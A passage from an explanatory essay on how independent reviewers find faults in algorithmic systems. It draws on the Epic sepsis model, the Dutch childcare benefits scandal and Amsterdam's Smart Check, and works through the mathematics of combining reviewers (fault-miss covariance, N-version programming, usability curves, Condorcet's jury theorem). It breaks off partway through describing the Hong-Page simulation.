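Obermeyer and colleagues described the product as typical of an approach used throughout the industry, so other scores probably had the same fault. A hospital can easily repeat the check by using its own medical records to compare how ill its patients are at each of a vendor's scores, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

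### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, kills many hospital patients. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. The company also sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

Epic tested the first version of its sepsis model on its own data, which Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* describes as more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

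In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on about 38,000 stays at the university's hospitals and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for treating it, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use. They also discarded any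 score from after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use by then. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quoted Epic's reply that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low for ordinary ward staff, and that each hospital should tune its own. This is a fair objection to the alert figures, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the choice of threshold does not affect the AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold.

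Both sides also cited the same 183 patients, whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated promptly. Epic presented them as people the model might have helped. The researchers pointed out that they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find each one. Some hospitals might accept that workload for such a deadly condition, but they would need to know the figure to decide.

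Before the study came out, Michigan had already paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The complaints showed that the model was hard to work with, but not that it was inaccurate, because wards were full of very sick people in those first weeks of the pandemic. Michigan was also a customer of Epic, so its researchers were independent of the company but not of the hospitals running the model. This helps explain why they had the data and why the university could switch off the alerts.

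Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on each hospital's own patients and on a clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address the main criticisms, though Epic might have made them without the criticism.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's model at four health systems and found the new one better at all of them. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

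### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles meant to detect fraud in the childcare benefits system. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty.

The first people to see the problem were parents who knew they had done nothing wrong and lawyers who saw similar accusations in case after case, rather than people testing the software. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly. Neither warning stopped the wider problem. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions, the use of the algorithm became public in 2019, and the whole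 government resigned in 2021.

The ombudsman was separate from the tax authority and could publish criticism of it, but could not make it repay anyone. The power to publish criticism is the weakest that still counts as independent oversight, and it was not enough in this case.

The early warnings were about how officials treated families. Outsiders had not identified a faulty algorithm by 2017, and the algorithm only helped to choose whom to check. But if the authority had taken the complaints seriously and asked why it suspected these particular families, it would probably have examined its risk profiles much sooner.

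The Dutch still disagree about what to do instead. Algorithm Audit, a nonprofit that reviews systems for Dutch ministries, accepts the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International thinks governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If that is right, a review before launch cannot be enough, and somebody has to keep collecting complaints afterward.

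### Smart Check

Amsterdam designed Smart Check with this scandal in mind. The city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It also checked more than the owners in the other four cases seem to have. Its analysts measured the mistakes of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first version of the model had the opposite biases, and was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

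The figures that Lighthouse Reports published show why the city's choice of measure mattered so much. For any group,

share of the group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of those flags that are wrong.

The first model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants for investigation, and 33.33% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.68% of the group. It flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants, and 39.60% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.70% of that group. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the share of flags that were wrong. The first measure equals the second multiplied by the group's flag rate, so both could be equal across the groups only if the model flagged the groups at the same rate or flagged no one wrongly. The city chose to equalize the share of each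 group wrongly flagged.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally for nearly two years, thought no choice of measure could rescue the project. In a letter to officials, he argued that correcting for nationality could leave a bias against migrant women, for example, and that correcting for that bias could leave another against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases would be hard to detect because there are so many possible groups. He also doubted that a city should use other people's past behaviour to judge what an applicant will do.

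The Participation Council, the committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had different concerns. One member, Anke van der Vliet, wanted to know whether the model would help or hurt her. The council objected in writing that the model was disproportionate and that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. Van der Vliet was not surprised to learn that the caseworkers were biased too, and said the council had always thought so. The council's members wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the constant demand for paperwork instead.

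De Zwart's main prediction, which was about the model, proved fairly accurate. The journalists found that the city's correction had made full-time parents worse off, though de Zwart had named other groups. Most of the council's objection was about values, so the pilot could not prove it right or wrong. Even a model that treated every group equally would have scored thousands of honest people as possible suspects.

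The city's own pilot produced the evidence that ended the project: the bias had reversed. Some of the team wanted to test for another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, decided to stop. He later explained that other parties would rightly have criticised a decision to continue with a biased algorithm. The outsiders had not persuaded the city to stop in 2022, but the prospect of public criticism seems to have made the pilot's bad results harder to ignore.

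Elected councillors played almost no part before then. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot, about four years after design began. The city roughly estimated the project's cost at €500,000, excluding Deloitte's fee.

Amsterdam then returned to using caseworkers alone, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. By mid-2025 it had postponed a promised report on those biases several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called returning to the old process "a bit like no decision". All the outside attention had been on the algorithm, and nobody had the same reason to review the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

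### What it took to find each fault

| Fault | What exposed it | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Face analysis: many errors on darker-skinned women | New data | Two researchers, one employed by Microsoft |
| Health score: cost standing in for illness | A different question | Outside researchers |
| Epic: late warnings counted as successes | A different question | Researchers at a hospital that used the model |
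| Childcare benefits: false accusations | Knowledge of people's lives | Parents and their lawyers |
| Smart Check: bias returned in reverse | New data | The city, through its pilot |
| Smart Check: bias against parents | A different question | Journalists |
| Smart Check: scoring everyone to find a few | Knowledge of people's lives | Benefit recipients and advocates |

The categories overlap. Buolamwini's own experience with face detection led her to collect new data, and someone the software had always recognised probably would not have thought to do so.

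In most of these cases the missing data were not hard to get. IBM could have downloaded 1,270 portraits from parliamentary websites as easily as two researchers did. Smart Check's pilot is the exception. More than half of the past cases in the model's training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. That mismatch probably explains why the model flagged too many people, a problem Lighthouse Reports thought a higher threshold could have fixed. The journalists could not fully explain why the bias had reversed. Nobody could have observed the reversal without running the model on live applications, so an outside reviewer with the same old data would probably have missed it too.

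Asking a different question takes even less work than collecting new data, once somebody has thought of the question. The vendor of the health score and Epic could both have defined success differently. They chose the definition that was easiest to obtain from billing records and then tested against it, so more testing of the same kind would never have exposed the fault. The best argument these cases offer for bringing in outsiders is that they have no reason to accept the designers' definition. Outsiders don't necessarily need special expertise in AI. Singh's objection depended mainly on knowing how hospitals bill and when doctors order antibiotics.

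Knowledge of people's lives is harder for a technical reviewer to supply, but it is also harder to turn into a finding. A single false accusation against a parent looks like a clerical error. A lawyer, ombudsman or journalist has to collect many such cases to show a pattern, and then someone with access to the system has to find the cause. The Participation Council could say that an unannounced home visit is serious even if the investigator finds nothing, but it could not have calculated that the model was unfair to parents.

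Many of these outsiders were also partly insiders. Gebru worked for one of the companies under review, and the Michigan researchers worked for a customer. A lawyer at the Dutch tax authority had warned the authority in 2017, and Amsterdam's own analysts found the first model's bias. The cases are good evidence for letting people who didn't design a system, and who have a different purpose in mind, examine it. They are weaker evidence that those people must come from another organisation, though the tax lawyer's experience shows how little an insider can achieve when superiors do not want to listen.

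### The reviews nobody hears about

In all five cases an outsider was right about something, which is partly why people still discuss them. Suppose outsiders examine 100 systems, find a serious fault in five, and publish only those five results. Readers will see five reviews and five successes, just as they would if outsiders had examined only five systems and found a serious fault in each.

Unpublished reviews make outsiders look better than they are, but restricted access may make them look worse. Amsterdam handed over its files promptly, which surprised the journalists, who had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. They soon realised that the city had been open because it had taken so much care. Rotterdam, which used a comparable model, told them it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never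 audited its model for bias. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) reported that Rotterdam officials had accidentally sent journalists key information, and that most municipalities reveal less. Busuioc pointed out that private vendors can refuse independent tests by citing trade secrets. The record therefore probably omits the owners with the most to hide and the faults a reviewer would find in their systems.

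Faults that designers fix themselves are also missing from the public record. If a company had noticed in 2016 that its software failed on darker-skinned women and corrected it before launch, no one outside would know. We know that Amsterdam's analysts found bias in 2022 only because the city released several versions of the model along with its internal tests. If it had released only the final version, journalists would have got all the credit for exposing a biased algorithm.

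Outsiders' failures are just as easy to overlook. Deloitte approved Smart Check, but this is remembered only as a detail in the story of what others discovered. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first model, and very few published a test of it. Some of the others may have tested it and been satisfied, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them themselves.

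Even with a complete list of reviews, someone would have to decide which findings were correct. ProPublica journalists compared defendants' scores from the COMPAS tool with what the defendants later did, and reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The vendor replied that the tool was fair by a different standard. Researchers then showed that no risk score could meet both standards, for much the same reason that Amsterdam could not equalise both of its measures. Busuioc described the dispute as unresolved in 2020. Whether ProPublica's review counts as a success or a false alarm depends on which standard one thinks courts should use.

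Medicine offers a fairer sample, because researchers there publish tests that support a vendor as well as tests that don't. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic had reported. A reader who knew only Michigan's result would conclude that Epic's figures were wrong, but the best result supports them. Accuracy depended heavily on where and how people tested the model, which neither Epic nor any single reviewer could have learned from one hospital.

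The 2026 outside review by Wong and colleagues mostly confirmed the vendor's claims. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version of its model at three sites. The reviewers tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so at least some of Epic's critics were willing to report favorable results.

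Their review was still worth doing. It found that the model could not reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. It also found that hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Classifying reviews only by whether they contradicted the vendor would miss both findings.

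The study also shows how much a reviewer's method can affect the verdict. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers judged the model once per hospital visit, but 0.76 when they judged each of its scores throughout the visit separately. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a vendor could quote the higher one while a critic quotes the lower. Doctors could also see the new model's alerts, which may have influenced whom they tested and treated for sepsis and so made the model look more accurate. The researchers did not measure whether it saved lives.

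Epic's model is one product in one field, and the hospitals that studied it were those with researchers who wanted to publish. To estimate how often outside review finds a real fault, someone would have to list reviews before knowing their results and follow up on every one, including those that found nothing. Laws that require an audit of every system of a certain kind, such as New York City's law on AI hiring tools, could in principle produce such a list.

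## How much a second reviewer adds

Nobody knows how many faults Smart Check or Epic's sepsis model contained, so we cannot tell from their histories how many more another reviewer would have found. Software researchers have made more progress by planting known faults in programs and recording who finds them. They have also worked out a formula for what a second reviewer adds, based on how many faults that reviewer misses and whether the first reviewer tends to miss the same ones.

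### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose an AI system for screening benefit claims has 100 faults. Fifty are in its data, such as missing records, and fifty are in the setting where officials use it, such as a warning letter that claimants misread. An engineer who misses 10% of the data faults and 70% of the setting faults misses 40 of the 100 and finds 60.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 40% of 100 faults on average. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the faults, so together they will find 84. But if the second reviewer is another engineer with the same strengths, both will miss 1% of the data faults and 49% of the setting faults. That averages 25%, so together they will find 75.

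If the second engineer is replaced by a caseworker with the opposite pattern, who misses 70% of the data faults and 10% of the setting faults, the chance that both reviewers miss a fault of either kind is 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. This pair therefore finds 93 of the 100 faults. The caseworker and the second engineer would each find 60 working alone, but the caseworker adds 33 faults to the first engineer's list, compared with 15 for the second engineer.

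*Covariance* measures this overlap. It is positive if the faults that are hard for one reviewer also tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. It is zero if the faults one reviewer struggles with give no clue about the other. For each fault, the calculation multiplies the difference between the first reviewer's miss rate and their own average by the same difference for the second reviewer. The covariance is the average of these products over all the faults. The engineer's miss rate on data faults is 0.3 below their average, while the caseworker's is 0.3 above. The reverse holds for setting faults, so their covariance is −0.09.

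Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the general result:

chance that both miss a fault = (first reviewer's average miss rate × second reviewer's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates across faults.

To prove the formula, let a(i) and b(i) be the chances that the first and second reviewers miss fault i. If they work separately, both miss it with probability a(i) × b(i). The chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is the average of this product over all the faults. By the definition of covariance, that average equals the product of the averages of a and b plus their covariance.

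When two reviewers are of the same kind, a(i) and b(i) are equal, and the covariance becomes the variance of a(i), which cannot be negative. They therefore find fewer faults than multiplication predicts, unless every fault is equally hard for them. If one engineer misses a fault, it is probably hard for engineers, so the next engineer will probably miss it too.

A second reviewer with different strengths can still add less than a second engineer. An outsider might miss 90% of the data faults and 60% of the setting faults. Their strengths are the opposite of the engineer's, so the covariance is negative, but they find only 25 faults alone. Together, the engineer and the outsider find 74.5 faults, slightly fewer than two engineers would.

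| Who joins the first engineer | Faults found alone | Product of average miss rates | Covariance | Chance that both miss | Faults the pair finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second engineer | 60 | 0.16 | +0.09 | 0.25 | 75 |
| Someone whose misses are unrelated | 60 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 84 |
| The caseworker | 60 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 93 |
| The outsider | 25 | 0.30 | −0.045 | 0.255 | 74.5 |

Two such outsiders would find only 41.5 faults, so an engineer would help an outsider far more than the reverse. Littlewood and colleagues proved that a mixed pair always beats both matched pairs if the matched pairs are equally good, which is rare in practice. One remedy they suggest is to give the weaker method more time until the two methods are about equally good.

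The formula also assumes that the reviewers work separately. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case met this condition at first, because each member wrote down doubts before the group talked. METR did not, because it read a draft of Anthropic's internal review before finishing its own. The formula doesn't account for the effects of reading a colleague's notes, which can show a reviewer where nobody has looked yet or draw the reviewer's attention to places the colleague has already checked.

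### Checking and testing railway programs

Littlewood and colleagues tried the formula on an earlier experiment with railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to check the code by reading it or to test the program by running it. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults, all taken from mistakes seen at signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

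The two groups often missed different faults. In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another.

| Share of faults left after two reviews | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

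A checker paired with a tester did best on both programs, even though checkers were better than testers on average. In the first program, the covariance between their misses was slightly positive, so the mixed pair did a little worse than it would have if the misses were unrelated, but it still beat two checkers. A second reviewer can therefore be the better choice without having the opposite strengths to the first.

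These percentages were calculated from how often individuals missed each fault, because nobody worked in pairs. The experiment also used only students and 16 faults, so the exact values mean little outside it. They are still better evidence than the engineer and caseworker examples, which use invented miss rates.

Littlewood and colleagues also looked for a case in which a mixed pair would miss more faults than a matched pair. They sorted the faults into two classes and assumed that a new program had equal numbers of each. They estimated that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, despite a negative covariance. But this estimate treats all the faults in a class as equally hard to find, which makes matched pairs look better than they are. Using the miss rates for individual faults, two testers would miss about 23%, more than the mixed pair. A weak but different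 reviewer, like the outsider, can be a worse choice than a second strong one, but the railway data contain no convincing example of this.

A count of faults also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a lethal dose. Littlewood and colleagues proved matching results for reliability, which weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail. By that measure, an outsider who found one extra fault that affected every claimant might add more than a caseworker who found 33 rare ones.

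### Programs that failed together

People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The best-known evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to do the same job, and a computer runs them all and accepts the majority answer. Engineers had hoped that the programs would fail independently, so that the majority would almost never be wrong.

In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently of one another, and described the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200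 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two of the cases, eight programs failed.

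Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the points could form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. They thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

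Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small problem and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using several versions brings some improvement over using one, but no agreement on how much.

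In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 69 programs they commissioned, 48 passed the trial cases. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Many contained the same geometric error, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

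Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the failures behind the 387 average. Voting handled that program well because the other two could outvote it. It helped much less with the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Using different AI models helps, but only to a point. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, none of them among the strongest now available, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from at least two models, and 27% when all three came from one. Even the best pair of models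 was no more reliable than the best model alone, which Nogueira and colleagues attribute to the models' tendency to fail on the same cases.

These experiments show that keeping people apart does not make their errors independent, although all of them tested writing programs, which is a different task from finding someone else's fault. Two auditors from rival firms could meet every test of independence from the company and from each other, and still overlook the same fault because they learned the same methods.

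### Third and later reviewers

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, studied what happens as the number of reviewers grows. They collected 11 studies in which test users or expert evaluators had looked for features of a software interface that would confuse people or slow them down. A simple curve fitted the results well:

problems found by i reviewers = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i).

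N is the total number of problems, and λ (lambda) is the chance that one reviewer finds an average problem. Each new reviewer finds the same share, λ, of the remaining problems, so each finds fewer new ones than the last. Across the studies, N averaged 41 and λ averaged 0.31. With those values, the first reviewer finds about 13 problems, the second adds 9, the third 6, the fourth 4 and the fifth 3, for a total of about 35 of the 41.

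Whether another reviewer is worth paying for depends on what a problem costs if it remains. Nielsen and Landauer assumed a medium-large project in which finding a problem was worth $15,000, each expert evaluator cost $600, and setting up the study cost $4,000. The sixteenth evaluator would on average find only a twentieth of a new problem, but that would be worth about $730. The seventeenth would not be worth the fee. If finding a problem was worth only $1,000, they would stop at nine evaluators.

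For the medium-large project, the return per dollar was highest at about four evaluators. Nielsen and Landauer thought it was usually better to use a few evaluators, fix the problems they find and then test the new version with a few more, because fixes often introduce new problems. This seems sensible for AI systems too, since a company may retrain or replace a model within months.

Evaluators' skill made a large difference in a study of a telephone banking system. A single evaluator without special training found 22% of the problems on average. A usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of interface found 60%.

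The curve assumes that one average rate applies to all problems and all reviewers. For the engineers in the earlier example λ is 0.6, so the curve predicts that three of them would find 94 of the 100 faults. They would find only 83, because by then most of the remaining faults would be ones that engineers tend to miss. It would take six engineers to find more faults than one engineer and one caseworker find together. If engineers always missed some kind of fault, no number of engineers would find it.

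Nielsen and Landauer knew they were simplifying, and their data show some signs of it. When 15 people tried out a set of office programs, 76 of the 145 problems found affected only one person. So many rare problems suggest that some were much harder to find than others, and that more testers would have found more.

The simplification can be dangerous when somebody uses the curve to decide when to stop. Nielsen and Landauer give a way to estimate the total from the first two reviewers:

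λ = 2 − (number found by two ÷ number found by one), and N = number found by one ÷ λ.

The two engineers each find 60 faults and together find 75, which gives a λ of 0.75 and an estimated total, N, of 80. Their manager would conclude that only five faults were left, when there are 25. Similar reviewers who keep finding the same faults can make a system look almost clean. The engineer and the caseworker's results would lead to an overestimate of 133 faults, but that would at least encourage someone to keep looking.

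### The cost of false alarms

Real reviewers sometimes raise alarms about things that are fine, which this section has ignored so far, and someone has to spend time checking each alarm. The University of Michigan's hospitals paused Epic's sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

Suppose the benefits system also has 400 features without faults, and each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of them. The first engineer then reports 60 real faults and 20 false ones. If a flag from either reviewer counts, and their false alarms are independent of each other, a second reviewer adds another 19 false alarms. The caseworker's 33 extra faults are worth that extra checking, but the second engineer's 15 are not if each false alarm takes a week to rule out.

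| Number of reviewers | Chance that at least one wrongly flags a given sound feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |

Two engineers might well raise the same false alarms, because they learned to worry about the same things. In that case the second would add fewer than 19 new ones. A reviewer with a different background will probably add more new false alarms as well as more new discoveries, so the case for differing reviewers depends partly on how easily someone can tell the discoveries from the false alarms.

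Acting only when two reviewers agree reduces false alarms. If their false alarms are unrelated, they will both flag only one of the 400 sound features. But under this rule, similar reviewers catch more faults than different ones. Two engineers would agree on 45 real faults, while the engineer and the caseworker would agree on only 27. Most of what the caseworker found was valuable because the engineer had missed it, and the rule would discard those findings. Amsterdam's Participation Council would likewise have lost any vote against the professional reviewers who approved Smart Check.

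The choice of voting rule matters less as reviewers become more alike. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that a committee whose members' errors are perfectly correlated accepts or rejects a proposal exactly as often as one member would, no matter how many votes it requires.

Letting one reviewer's flag trigger a check is usually better than letting it stop a project. This works for concerns that data can settle, such as the journalists' suspicion about parents, but not for the council's objection to the whole scheme.

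### Averaging numerical estimates

Sometimes reviewers have to estimate a number instead of finding a fault. Suppose three reviewers estimate what percentage of applicants a model wrongly flags. They say 4, 6 and 14, and the true figure is 9. Their average is 8, which is closer than any of the three estimates.

The *diversity prediction theorem*, associated with the researchers Lu Hong and Scott Page, describes how this happens:

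squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

The individual errors are 5, 3 and 5, so the average squared error is (25 + 9 + 25)/3 = 19⅔. The variance is the average squared distance from the group's estimate of 8. Those distances are 4, 2 and 6, so the variance is (16 + 4 + 36)/3 = 18⅔. The average squared error minus the variance is 1, which is the squared error of the group's estimate.

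Because variance cannot be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, though it can be larger than the best member's. A city that already knew which of its analysts was most accurate might do better to ask only that analyst.

Raising the variance in the equation does not always reduce the group's error, because changing an estimate also changes the average squared error. The group's error depends on whether the individual errors cancel out, which variance alone does not show. If the third person says 26 instead of 14, the variance rises from 18⅔ to 98⅔, but the average squared error rises even more, from 19⅔ to 107⅔. The group's estimate is now 12, and its squared error has gone from 1 to 9. If the third person had said 17, the variance would also have risen, but the group's estimate would have been exactly right.

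Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes this criticism with another example, in which the variance more than triples and the squared error becomes over forty times larger. Romaniega also points out that the variance can never exceed the average squared error, so a group whose estimates are extremely spread out must contain some very bad ones.

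Romaniega accuses Page of getting this wrong in a lecture where Page blamed the "madness of crowds" on like-minded people who are all incorrect. A large group error requires a large average error, but the variance could also be large, as it is with estimates of 4, 6 and 26. Romaniega acknowledges that Page avoids the mistake in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page warns that choosing the three people with the most diverse estimates makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate. They therefore disagree little about this theorem. Hong and Page's better-known claim, that diverse groups can beat groups of the best problem solvers, rests on a different proof.

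A manager choosing reviewers cannot calculate the reviewers' average error or the group's error, because both depend on the true answer. The manager can measure only how much the reviewers disagree. Wide disagreement might mean that they have different and useful information, or that some of them are guessing.

### Voting on a yes-or-no question

A panel may also have to decide a single question, such as whether a system is safe enough to launch. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed when a majority is more reliable than one person. *Condorcet's jury theorem* assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the votes are independent. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

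When two people join a panel with an odd number of members, they can change the result only if the panel was divided by a single vote and both vote against its majority. If each person's probability of being right, p, is 0.7, the majority of a panel that close is wrong 30% of the time. Both newcomers are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. They therefore correct a mistake with probability 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147 and spoil a correct decision with probability 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063, so they help more often than they hurt. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a full proof, including the result that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

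If each reviewer is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right 78% of the time, a panel of five 84% and a panel of eleven 92%. Those figures apply before anyone has voted; once the votes are known, the majority's reliability depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers, whose majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. Two reviewers who agree with each other would be just as reliable, because the other twelve votes cancel out. A company that announces only that "a majority of our 14 reviewers approved" therefore leaves out the most useful number, the margin.

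Condorcet concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that very large ones are almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as controversial. The usual objection is that votes are not independent. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists discussion among voters, shared sources of information and strategic voting as reasons votes might be correlated. If the correlation is high, extra voters mostly repeat what the others have said.

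A panel can still be useful when its members' votes are correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises Krishna Ladha's 1992 finding that a majority can beat the average voter under broad conditions, though its advantage shrinks as the correlation grows. Strong positive correlation can keep the majority's accuracy well below certainty, however many people vote. Negative correlation between groups of voters can improve accuracy, even if some of them are poorly informed.

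Reviewers of AI systems often rely on the same source, the company's own report. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this breaks Condorcet's assumption of independence, because the jurors respond to the evidence and not directly to the truth. Suppose a company's safety report is misleading one time in ten, and each reviewer reaches the right verdict 75% of the time when the report is accurate but only 25% of the time when it is misleading. Each reviewer is then right 70% of the time overall, as before. But a panel of eleven is right only 87% of the time, compared with 92% if their votes were independent. Even a panel of thousands could not exceed 90%, because its majority would almost always be wrong when the report was misleading.

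Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is right more often than wrong. The safety report is an example, because no way of describing the case satisfies both. Across all panels, each reviewer is right more often than wrong, but the votes are not independent. The votes are independent among panels that read a misleading report, but there each reviewer is wrong more often than right.

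METR made a mistake about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees because it relied on the company's account. Ten more reviewers with the same account would probably have made the same mistake, but a single reviewer who had spoken to the employees might have caught it.

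## The claim that diversity beats ability, and the dispute over its proof

The formula for two reviewers implies that a reviewer with different strengths can add more than a second expert of the same kind, but only if that reviewer is good enough. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), based on a computer simulation and a theorem. They reported that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers did better than a team of the pool's best individuals.

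Although nothing in the simulation resembles a person, people have since used its result to argue for democracy, changes in medicine and diversity policies. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) mentions a brief to the US Supreme Court that relied on the result to support diversity in the armed forces.

### The simulation

The simulation has 2,000 possible solutions to a problem, arranged in a ring. Each has a random value up to 100, and higher is better. A problem solver, or *agent*, is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, such as (3, 7, 12). The order matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

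An agent searches like this:

1. It starts at some point on the ring and checks the solution 3 places clockwise. If that one has a higher value, the agent moves there. Otherwise it stays.
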